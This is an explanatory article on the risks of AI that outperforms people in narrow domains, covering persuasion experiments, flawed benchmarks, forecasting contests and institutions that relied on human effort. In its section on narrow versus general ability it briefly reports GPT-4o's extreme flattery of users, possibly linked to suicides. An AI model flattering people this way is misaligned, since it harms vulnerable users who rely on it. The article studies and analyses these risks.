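# Societal risks from AI systems that surpass human performance in specific domains

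## What it means for AI to surpass people in one domain

Artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses people in a domain when it does better than they do at one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, whatever its ability at everything else. This can happen long before any AI matches people at every kind of task. Board-game programs have outplayed people for decades. Since about 2024, general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to outperform experts in areas that matter more to society, including laboratory biology and persuasion. The effects extend beyond the task itself because laws, markets and security practices developed around what people could do at human speed and cost.

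### The basic terms

A *domain* is a limited set of tasks that share a standard of success. Spelling is a domain because answers can be checked against a dictionary, but running a household is not, because no single score covers cooking, paying bills and resolving quarrels.

A system *surpasses* human performance when it does better than a stated group of people, the *human comparator*, on a stated task, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. Nobody can check a claim of superhuman ability that doesn't name the comparator. For example, a satnav surpasses a tourist at finding the quickest way across Lisbon, but that doesn't show that it surpasses a taxi driver with thirty years in the city. The result of that second comparison may also depend on conditions, such as whether there is a football match that day.

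*Uneven ability*, which many researchers call jaggedness, means that one system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. A chatbot might explain a clause in a mortgage contract as well as a solicitor and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. People are uneven too, but they usually know something about their weak spots and work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI failures, by contrast, don't fit our intuitions about what skill at one task implies for the next. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes the failures as local and opaque, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

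*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a small example of errors that an average score did not reveal. On ordinary inputs to an artificial prediction task, neural networks came within 0.0003 bits of the ideal, more than thirty times better than the researchers' pass mark. On inputs the researchers constructed as probes, the predicted probabilities were off by as much as a quarter.

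*AI mediation* means that AI selects, writes, answers or acts between a person and other people, information or services. Someone who chooses a washing machine by asking an assistant, without opening a review or a shop's own page, has made a mediated choice. People also use AI this way outside shopping. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

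A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, regardless of exposure or defences. A bottle of bleach under the sink is a hazard. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm, given the exposure and defences. If there is a toddler in the house and the cupboard is unlocked, the risk of poisoning is high.

A run of computer failures in November 2026 shows why analysts should separate hazards from harms. Within days, Microsoft 365 failed around the world, US aviation authorities halted departing flights, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* that AI had helped to triple the number of software vulnerabilities discovered, compared with the same period a year earlier. That figure is her own, not an official count, and it describes a hazard. The explanations for the failures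 collected in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) were a server bug, overloaded old equipment and bad updates. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw "zero evidence" of a link between the failures. Perlroth said that nothing she had heard contradicted the bad-update account, though she suspects that the rush to patch AI-discovered flaws makes bad updates more likely. She may be right, but until someone documents that chain for a particular outage, analysts have no established link between the growing hazard and the harm the outages caused.

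### Specialised systems and general models

A chess engine and a chatbot can both beat experts at something, but they pose different problems for anyone trying to foresee their consequences. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes them by how predictable they are. A top chess program's results are unpredictable because it plays moves no human could foresee, but its scope and behaviour are known because it only plays chess. With a general-purpose model, the results, scope and behaviour are all uncertain. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it gained many abilities that they had neither intended nor predicted.

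A chess engine only plays chess, so the ways it might affect society are few and can all be listed. A general model that surpasses people at finding software flaws can also write emails, read manuals and make plans, perhaps at a middling level, and these weaker skills can help it use the flaws it finds to attack a target.

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), is the best-known attempt to put narrow and general AI systems on one scale. It defines five levels of performance for each kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's examples of narrow systems also give a short history of machines overtaking people.

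| Level | Threshold | Examples in the narrow column |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of toxic comments |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
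| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish and AlphaZero (board games), AlphaFold (protein structure) |

Above the lowest level, the percentiles count only adults who have the skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent. Morris and colleagues did not fully follow this rule when they rated DALL-E 2 as Expert, because they compared its pictures with what most people can draw, and that group includes many people who lack the skill. AlphaGo's grade depends on the source. Morris and colleagues rated it Virtuoso, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts it as superhuman in its one domain.

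In the general column, the chatbots of 2023 were rated Emerging, and no system was rated higher. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so a modest overall rating can hide a superhuman skill. Morris and colleagues therefore asked developers to publish the mix of levels for each model. They also warned that the order in which systems acquire skills may matter for safety, and gave the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

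Later work revised the scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced the split between narrow and general with five grades of generality, which suits the many systems that are neither narrow nor fully general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single grade with a profile across ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition. It also compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with adults who have the relevant skill. The same system can therefore look stronger on the newer scale without having improved. Faculties such as attention and memory are also not domains in the sense that matters here, and Burnell and colleagues insist that such a profile cannot replace tests of a system in the job it will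 do.

### The picture in late 2026

AI exceeds human experts at:

- Chess, Go and the prediction of protein structure, where specialised systems have led for years.
- Answering difficult questions in biology and chemistry, and troubleshooting laboratory work, on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of 2025.
- Persuading people in conversation, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026).

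AI falls short of people at:

- Counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long jobs, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February.
- Storing new long-term memories, a critical weakness of the models that *A Definition of AGI* (2025) examined.
- Coordinating with teammates in a cooperative video game, if one trusts a company's press release, Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026).

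Disputed or unsettled:

- Reviewing scholarly papers, where the claim that AI now beats paid experts rests on a working paper still awaiting peer review, described in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*.
- Spotting errors in clinical studies, where a computer scientist quoted in Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* calls the comparison with human reviewers somewhat unfair.
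- Forecasting company earnings, where a start-up's system beat Wall Street's estimates in a journalist's own trial, which Roberts (2026) recounts in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*.
- Finding and exploiting software flaws, where the UK AI Security Institute saw the first success on expert-level tasks in 2025, a result that newer models have probably left behind.

The middle group is the least durable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* concedes that developers might fix the failure it uses as an illustration before the article is published. Domains also need to be defined carefully. In UK AI Security Institute tests, models scored far above PhD holders on biology questions but could not reliably design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Neither result shows whether models are better than biologists overall.

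### Whether narrow ability is dangerous or safe

People who agree that AI's abilities are uneven still draw opposite conclusions from this. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the debate over AGI distracts from nearer threats. A malicious expert who wants to create a new biological weapon needs a model that is highly capable in biology, whatever its other abilities. The article makes a similar argument about large-scale cyberattacks and a novice trying to build a dirty bomb. It concludes that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks are likely to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It concedes that loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, does depend on AGI.

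Aguirre reads AGI as autonomous general intelligence and sees the worst danger in systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting without oversight), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that does not combine all three at a high level can be extremely capable and remain a tool, provided that its engineers make it controllable in proportion to its power. He would cap the computing power that goes into AI, impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties, and offer safe harbours from that liability to those who build more limited systems. His "Tool AI" may include general models of roughly ordinary human ability as well as narrow systems. He grants that it would be "highly disruptive", but thinks its risks can be governed like those of other powerful technologies.

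The two positions are largely compatible. Transformer's claim is about which harms come first and how little generality they require. Aguirre's is about the extreme case, systems that people could not take back once they had built them. Both could be right, since a world that stopped at Tool AI could avoid loss of control and still suffer an engineered epidemic.

Aguirre and Transformer disagree over whether low generality and low autonomy are evidence that a system is safe. Consider a model that is better than every laboratory at designing pathogens, does nothing else and acts only on command. It has only one of Aguirre's three properties, so it doesn't trigger his strictest rules, but for Transformer it is close to a perfect example of a catastrophe. Aguirre's scheme also regulates specialised systems in proportion to their risk, and a regulator could put the pathogen model in a high tier,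 which narrows the disagreement a good deal. The remaining problem is that whoever holds a tool controls it, so even a fully obedient model doesn't protect people from an owner who wants to harm them.

Transformer's argument also has a weakness, because one of the harms it says have already begun involves a general-purpose chatbot. It cites the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that may have played a part in several suicides. The example supports the view that a general model with one outsized ability can hurt people, but it is little evidence about specialised systems, and the claim that those will come first is still a prediction. The example is also a problem for Aguirre, whose rules seem to permit a chatbot as capable as GPT-4o.

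The breadth of an AI system's abilities helps identify the kind of harm it might cause, but is a poor guide to how much. Morris and colleagues expected the risks of all narrow systems to stem mostly from what people do with them, and loss of control becomes a serious concern only as autonomy and generality rise. But narrow systems can differ greatly in how much harm they make possible. Stockfish has outplayed every human for years and has caused little harm beyond some cheating at chess, while a system equally superior in virology could do far more harm.

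### The steps of a risk analysis

The analysis proceeds in this order:

1. **Establish the ability:** state what the system does better than whom, on which task, by what measure and under what conditions.
2. **Find what human limits protected:** identify the rules and institutions that worked only because people were slow, scarce, expensive or prone to tire.
3. **Map mediation:** locate the points at which AI stands between people and what they read, buy and decide.
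4. **Compare actors:** set the system beside criminals, states, companies and automated markets, all of which can already damage institutions or many people at once, and note what is new.
5. **Trace pathways:** write out the chain of events that leads from the hazard to a harm, link by link.
6. **Estimate:** work out the marginal risk, which is the risk with the AI system minus the baseline risk that would exist without it.
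7. **Account for adaptation:** adjust the estimate for the defences that people can prepare between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, a period that those who see AI as a normal technology expect to be long.
8. **Decide:** compare the result with a risk threshold, a level of ability or expected harm at which a stated decision must follow.

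## How to establish that a system surpasses people, and at what

The analysis starts with the system's ability, because any mistake here carries over into every later estimate. The analyst chooses the task, the human comparator, the conditions, the measure and the margin, preferably in writing and before seeing any results.

### The five choices

The *task* used to test a system should resemble the activity that could affect society. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers. They think this is very weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises recall, which language models are good at, and neglects practical skills that are hard to score. In their view, the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble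 professional work.

How much it means for a system to beat people depends on the *human comparator*, the people it is tested against. If a scam operation is considering replacing its staff with AI, the relevant comparison is with those staff, who may not be very skilled. If the worry is that AI could out-argue a government's negotiators, a comparison with the general public is almost useless. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. A developer who calls the participants experts must also name their field. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of reference.

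The *conditions* include time, tools, medium and incentives. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to outside tools. This is easy to get wrong. A participant paid a flat fee may skim the question, and a model with web search has an unfair advantage over a person without it. Text also favours a language model more than a face-to-face conversation would.

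The *measure* can be an average or a worst case. An average suits a system that will do something many times at low stakes, such as sorting email. A worst case suits any system that works as a guard. A bank's fraud filter can beat human staff on average and still let the bank lose a lot of money if criminals find one kind of payment that it always lets through. An attacker may need only one success, so a hacking tool that fails nine times in ten is still dangerous if attempts cost almost nothing.

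The *margin* needs a range as well as a number, usually the 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval for AI's lead includes zero, the data don't establish a lead, but that alone doesn't establish a tie. Anyone who wants to claim a tie should decide beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check that the whole interval fits within that limit in both directions. With a limit of 2 points, an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 supports a tie, but an interval from −9 to 9 is too wide to support either a tie or a lead.

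### A worked example: persuasion

The persuasion study mentioned in the first section made most of these choices unusually well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), its current version, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, which left less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

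In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a ChatGPT model about something non-political, so an effect of 5 points means that agreement was 5 points higher than after the neutral chat. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were instructed to persuade by supplying information, which earlier research had found to work best.

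The researchers put most of their effort into the human comparison groups. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round elimination tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
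|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

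Changing only the group that AI is compared with halves its lead, from 8.2 points to 4.1. A report based only on tests of random laypeople would have been accurate but would have given a poor idea of how AI compares with a professional.

The 4.6 comes from pooling three experiments, while the 4.1 comes from the second experiment alone, so the half-point difference between the last two rows doesn't measure how much coaching narrowed the gap. Within the first experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, so the like-for-like change is from 6.0 to 4.1. The debaters themselves improved by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

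The debaters gained little from very thorough coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims.

A group with a lower average could still include a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best reached 9.9 points, against an AI average of 13.9. However, the conclusion applies only to the people tested, who included no politicians, experienced salespeople or negotiators, and who were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A message from a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive.

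### Holding the AI to human speed

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and pace.

The delay was simple to impose, but length was harder to control because the models kept missing their word limits. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day to (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* the share of conversations already collected and *M* the model's average so far. For example, if the goal were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

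Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. Still, together these results are good evidence that AI won by fitting more material into the same conversation.

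The AI in this study was superhuman only in throughput, the amount of work done per unit of time. Over a whole conversation, the slowed AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after weeks of preparation, and about twice as persuasive as a random member of the public. It used more replies than the coached debaters, though, averaging 6.4 turns per conversation compared with their 4.7.

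Training human advocates to argue like the AI is unlikely to restore parity, since the debaters had that training and still lost. A messaging platform that capped the length and speed of replies might remove AI's advantage over experts within a conversation. The platform would have to enforce the cap, because a propagandist has no reason to adopt one. The cap also wouldn't limit the number of conversations. A debater who spends 14 minutes on each can finish about four an hour, while an operator with enough computing power can run thousands at once. The experiments compared single conversations, so they didn't measure this advantage in volume, which may well be more dangerous than the advantage in length and speed.

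Audiences do not reliably filter out falsehoods either. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems.

Time weakens the effects more. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using AI's immediate effect to forecast lasting opinion change would therefore overstate the change about sevenfold, at least for a single conversation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations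 add up, which also matters for estimating effects on elections.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision.

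This experiment had no slowed version of the AI, so it can't show whether throughput explains the result. Earlier research found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the explanation for AI's lead in changing opinions may not apply to changing behaviour.

### How claims of superhuman ability go wrong

Some tests reject correct answers. The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. OpenAI audited the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). A flawless programmer could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading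 models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Because these errors push scores in opposite directions, nobody can tell whether a high score overstates or understates a model's ability. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

A related fault is that the inputs to a test can include information that reveals the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

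Forecasting has the same problem when researchers test a model on past events, because the model may have read about the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, questions several claims of human-level forecasting for this reason. In one of them, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. The researchers had statistically corrected the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

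Scores also depend on the software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, which feeds it information and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model, on the same day, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context. The standard score is the appropriate one for comparing models, but the higher score is more useful for estimating what a determined user could achieve, because that user will build or buy better software.

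A safety test that covers only the bare model could miss what a single developer can add with scaffolding, the software built around the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that bots in Metaculus tournaments gained about as much from good scaffolding as from nine months of progress in the underlying models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer in Texas spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026.

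Weak human baselines are harder to spot because calling people "experts" makes a baseline look strong. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with the 2026 AI systems relied on statistical extrapolation. The institute listed this among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

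Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters in the comparison had stopped forecasting two years earlier. It added that they had worked largely alone and made few updates to their forecasts, although forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the human baseline is fair.

ForecastBench also shows that scores depend on what information participants have. On half of its questions, both people and most AI systems could see the price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculated how much seeing the price helped. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering "50%" every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Most of those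 models' apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the market. The top AI system and the superforecasters came close to demonstrating that they could beat the market.

Some claims come with no comparison group. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Journalists and bloggers write about winners, and a reader who doesn't know how many people gave a bot $35 and lost it can't tell whether this result came from skill or luck.

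Finally, a high average can hide a weakness that an opponent can exploit. Go programs had been far stronger than any human for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, a leading program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into blunders that a decent amateur would avoid, not by playing Go well. Human experts then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

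The obvious response was to train the programs against the trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same trick. Go favours defenders about as much as any setting does, because its rules are fixed and practice games are nearly unlimited. A "superhuman" system's average score is therefore a weak reason to trust it as a guard, and paying people to try to break it is a better test.

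### The argument from irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever get far ahead of people in some of the areas that cause the most concern. Their argument has five parts:

1. The fair comparison is with people who use tools, including AI.
2. The most important limit on human ability is speed, which is why machines beat people so decisively at chess.
3. Few real tasks require superhuman speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.
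4. Many other tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning that chance decides part of the outcome and no amount of skill can remove it.
5. In forecasting and persuasion, trained people are already close to that limit.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

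A little arithmetic shows how irreducible error works. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's real probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the average score of a perfect forecaster. A decent forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01, for an average of 0.22, so even a perfect AI could improve on that person's score by less than 5%.

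The weak point is *p*, because the "real" probability of an election result depends on what the forecaster knows. A race that looks like 70% from the national polls might look like 85% to someone who has also read every local newspaper, and for that person the floor is about 0.13. Some errors that seem irreducible to a person with a week to read may disappear for a system that can read much more. The premises about chance and speed therefore aren't independent, because speed lowers the floor if it lets a system take in more information.

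### What the forecasting results of 2026 show

Metaculus runs the most useful test, because it uses questions about events that haven't happened yet and compares a team of its best human forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the best bots. In its head-to-head score, zero means a tie and a negative number means that the humans won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, but the bots' score improved greatly in about a year.

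Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot in the summer season. The choice of bots for the comparison mattered as much as the choice of people, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, taking first, second and fifth place in the cup that ended in September. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had already described such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

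The prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't clearly passed them. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the Pros use language models themselves, which makes them close to the comparison group that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

A tie in 2026 fits two explanations. People and machines may both have reached the limit of what anyone can know, in which case the bots' scores should stay near zero for years. Or the bots may still be improving, and their scores should turn positive. The change from spring to summer was too small to favour either explanation.

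There is evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than at least one respected benchmark, the prediction market Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US races on the day before the November election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races on a single day is a small sample, and the comparison didn't include an AI system. Still, if people can outperform the market, a system that only matches it may have room to improve.

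Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Not enough time has passed to test how well AI predicts events several years ahead.

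### Persuasion and self-interest

The persuasion experiments are stronger evidence against the argument. They challenge its premise that speed seldom matters outside tasks like chess and reactor control. Slowing the AI down eliminated its lead even in conversations about housing policy, which don't appear to need fast calculation. Similarly, Telling the Future says that an AI forecaster can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled person a week. The experiments also challenge, at least for political opinions, the premise that trained people are near the limit of persuasion. World-class debaters moved people by 8 to 10 points, while AI moved them by 13 or 14.

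Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that they specified people with simple automated tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited. These restrictions usefully kept AI-written text out of the human side, but they also prevented debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared. If the AI won by producing more material, prepared paragraphs might close much of the gap, and a future study should test this.

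The prediction about self-interest is mostly untested. People give up nothing by agreeing with a stranger about a policy. Donating part of a £1 bonus does cost them money, but people often give to charity willingly, and most donors would say that the gift reflects what they care about. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in 2025 about an earlier evaluation in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. It applies equally to the newer donation study, where the bonus was only £1.

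A proper test would have an AI or a skilled human try to talk people into a choice that is plainly bad for them, such as taking £5 instead of £20 when nobody benefits from the difference. Ethics boards would want participants fully debriefed and repaid afterwards. Until researchers run a test like this, an analyst estimating the damage from AI-assisted fraud shouldn't apply the threefold advantage from the donation study, because nobody has shown that it holds when agreeing to the request would hurt the person.

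## How to find what human limits had been protecting

Many institutions work only because some act requires effort, time or rare skill. The second step of the analysis is to find these institutions. Usually nobody has recorded that they depend on the act being difficult, because there was no need to.

arXiv, the website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, is a clear case. As Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit on how many papers anyone could produce. Volunteer moderators restrained the few people who went well above it, and the work of writing a paper restrained everyone else. On 1 October 2026, with that limit gone, arXiv introduced one of its own: two new submissions per author per month.

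### Listing the assumptions

The method is to list what the institution assumes about the cost, speed, number and skill of the people involved, then remove each assumption in turn and ask what fails. For example, a hypothetical town council might invite written objections to building plans, read all of them, and treat the number of letters as a measure of local feeling.

| | What the council assumes | What fails without it |
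|---|---|---|
| Cost | A letter takes an evening to write, so the writer must care | The number of letters no longer measures how strongly people feel |
| Speed | Letters arrive throughout the six-week notice period | Hundreds arrive in the last hour, and officials vote without reading them |
| Number | Each letter comes from a different resident | One person sends 300 letters in 300 styles |
| Skill | Few residents can raise a point that needs a lawyer's answer | Every letter cites case law, some of it invented, and the council has one lawyer |

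Speed is easy to overlook until something goes wrong, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading sent US share prices down and back up within minutes.

The people who run an institution may struggle to list its assumptions, since they have never seen them fail. Concrete questions work better:

- "What do you conclude about someone from the fact that they sent you this?" finds *costly signals*, acts that are evidence of a quality because they take effort.
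- "What would you do on Monday if ten times as many arrived?" finds *overload of checking*.
- "Which of your records are public but too tedious for anyone to piece together?" finds *practical obscurity*, the protection people get when information about them is available but expensive to connect.

An analyst may mistakenly treat every human limit as a safeguard. Needing an evening to write to the council also keeps out residents who write badly or work nights, and AI may help them be heard. An analyst may also wrongly assume that the institution worked well before AI, which evidence of its error rate from that period can help check.

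### When effort stops being evidence

A costly signal works when sending it is easier for people who have some quality than for people who lack it. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. For example, a good programmer can quickly write a job application tailored to the post, while a weak one needs longer to produce anything convincing and may not bother.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, including nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared.

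To measure tailoring, they had a language model mark each proposal on nine criteria, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has understood its goal. The other four are generic, such as clear English. If *C* is the total for the five job-specific criteria and *G* the total for the generic ones, the score is

(18/28) × (2*C* + *G*)

which runs from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert set *C* to zero if the proposal was almost a copy of another by the same worker.

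Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher than another had the same advantage as a bid about $26 lower, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, that advantage was worth about $15. This comparison understates the fall because scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. By the paper's estimates, the value of one point fell from about $9 to about $3.

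Employers had been paying for evidence of effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, but among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. A signal can be useful even if it takes little effort. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal.

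The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data, then removed written proposals so that employers could see only prices and track records. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when price mattered more. Track records could not replace the information lost with the proposals, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

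These hiring changes are an estimate of what would happen if the signal disappeared completely. In the real market, the signal had weakened a great deal but still had some value in 2024, so the 19% doesn't measure what happened to freelancers. In the simulation, losing the signal mostly changed who got the work, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%.

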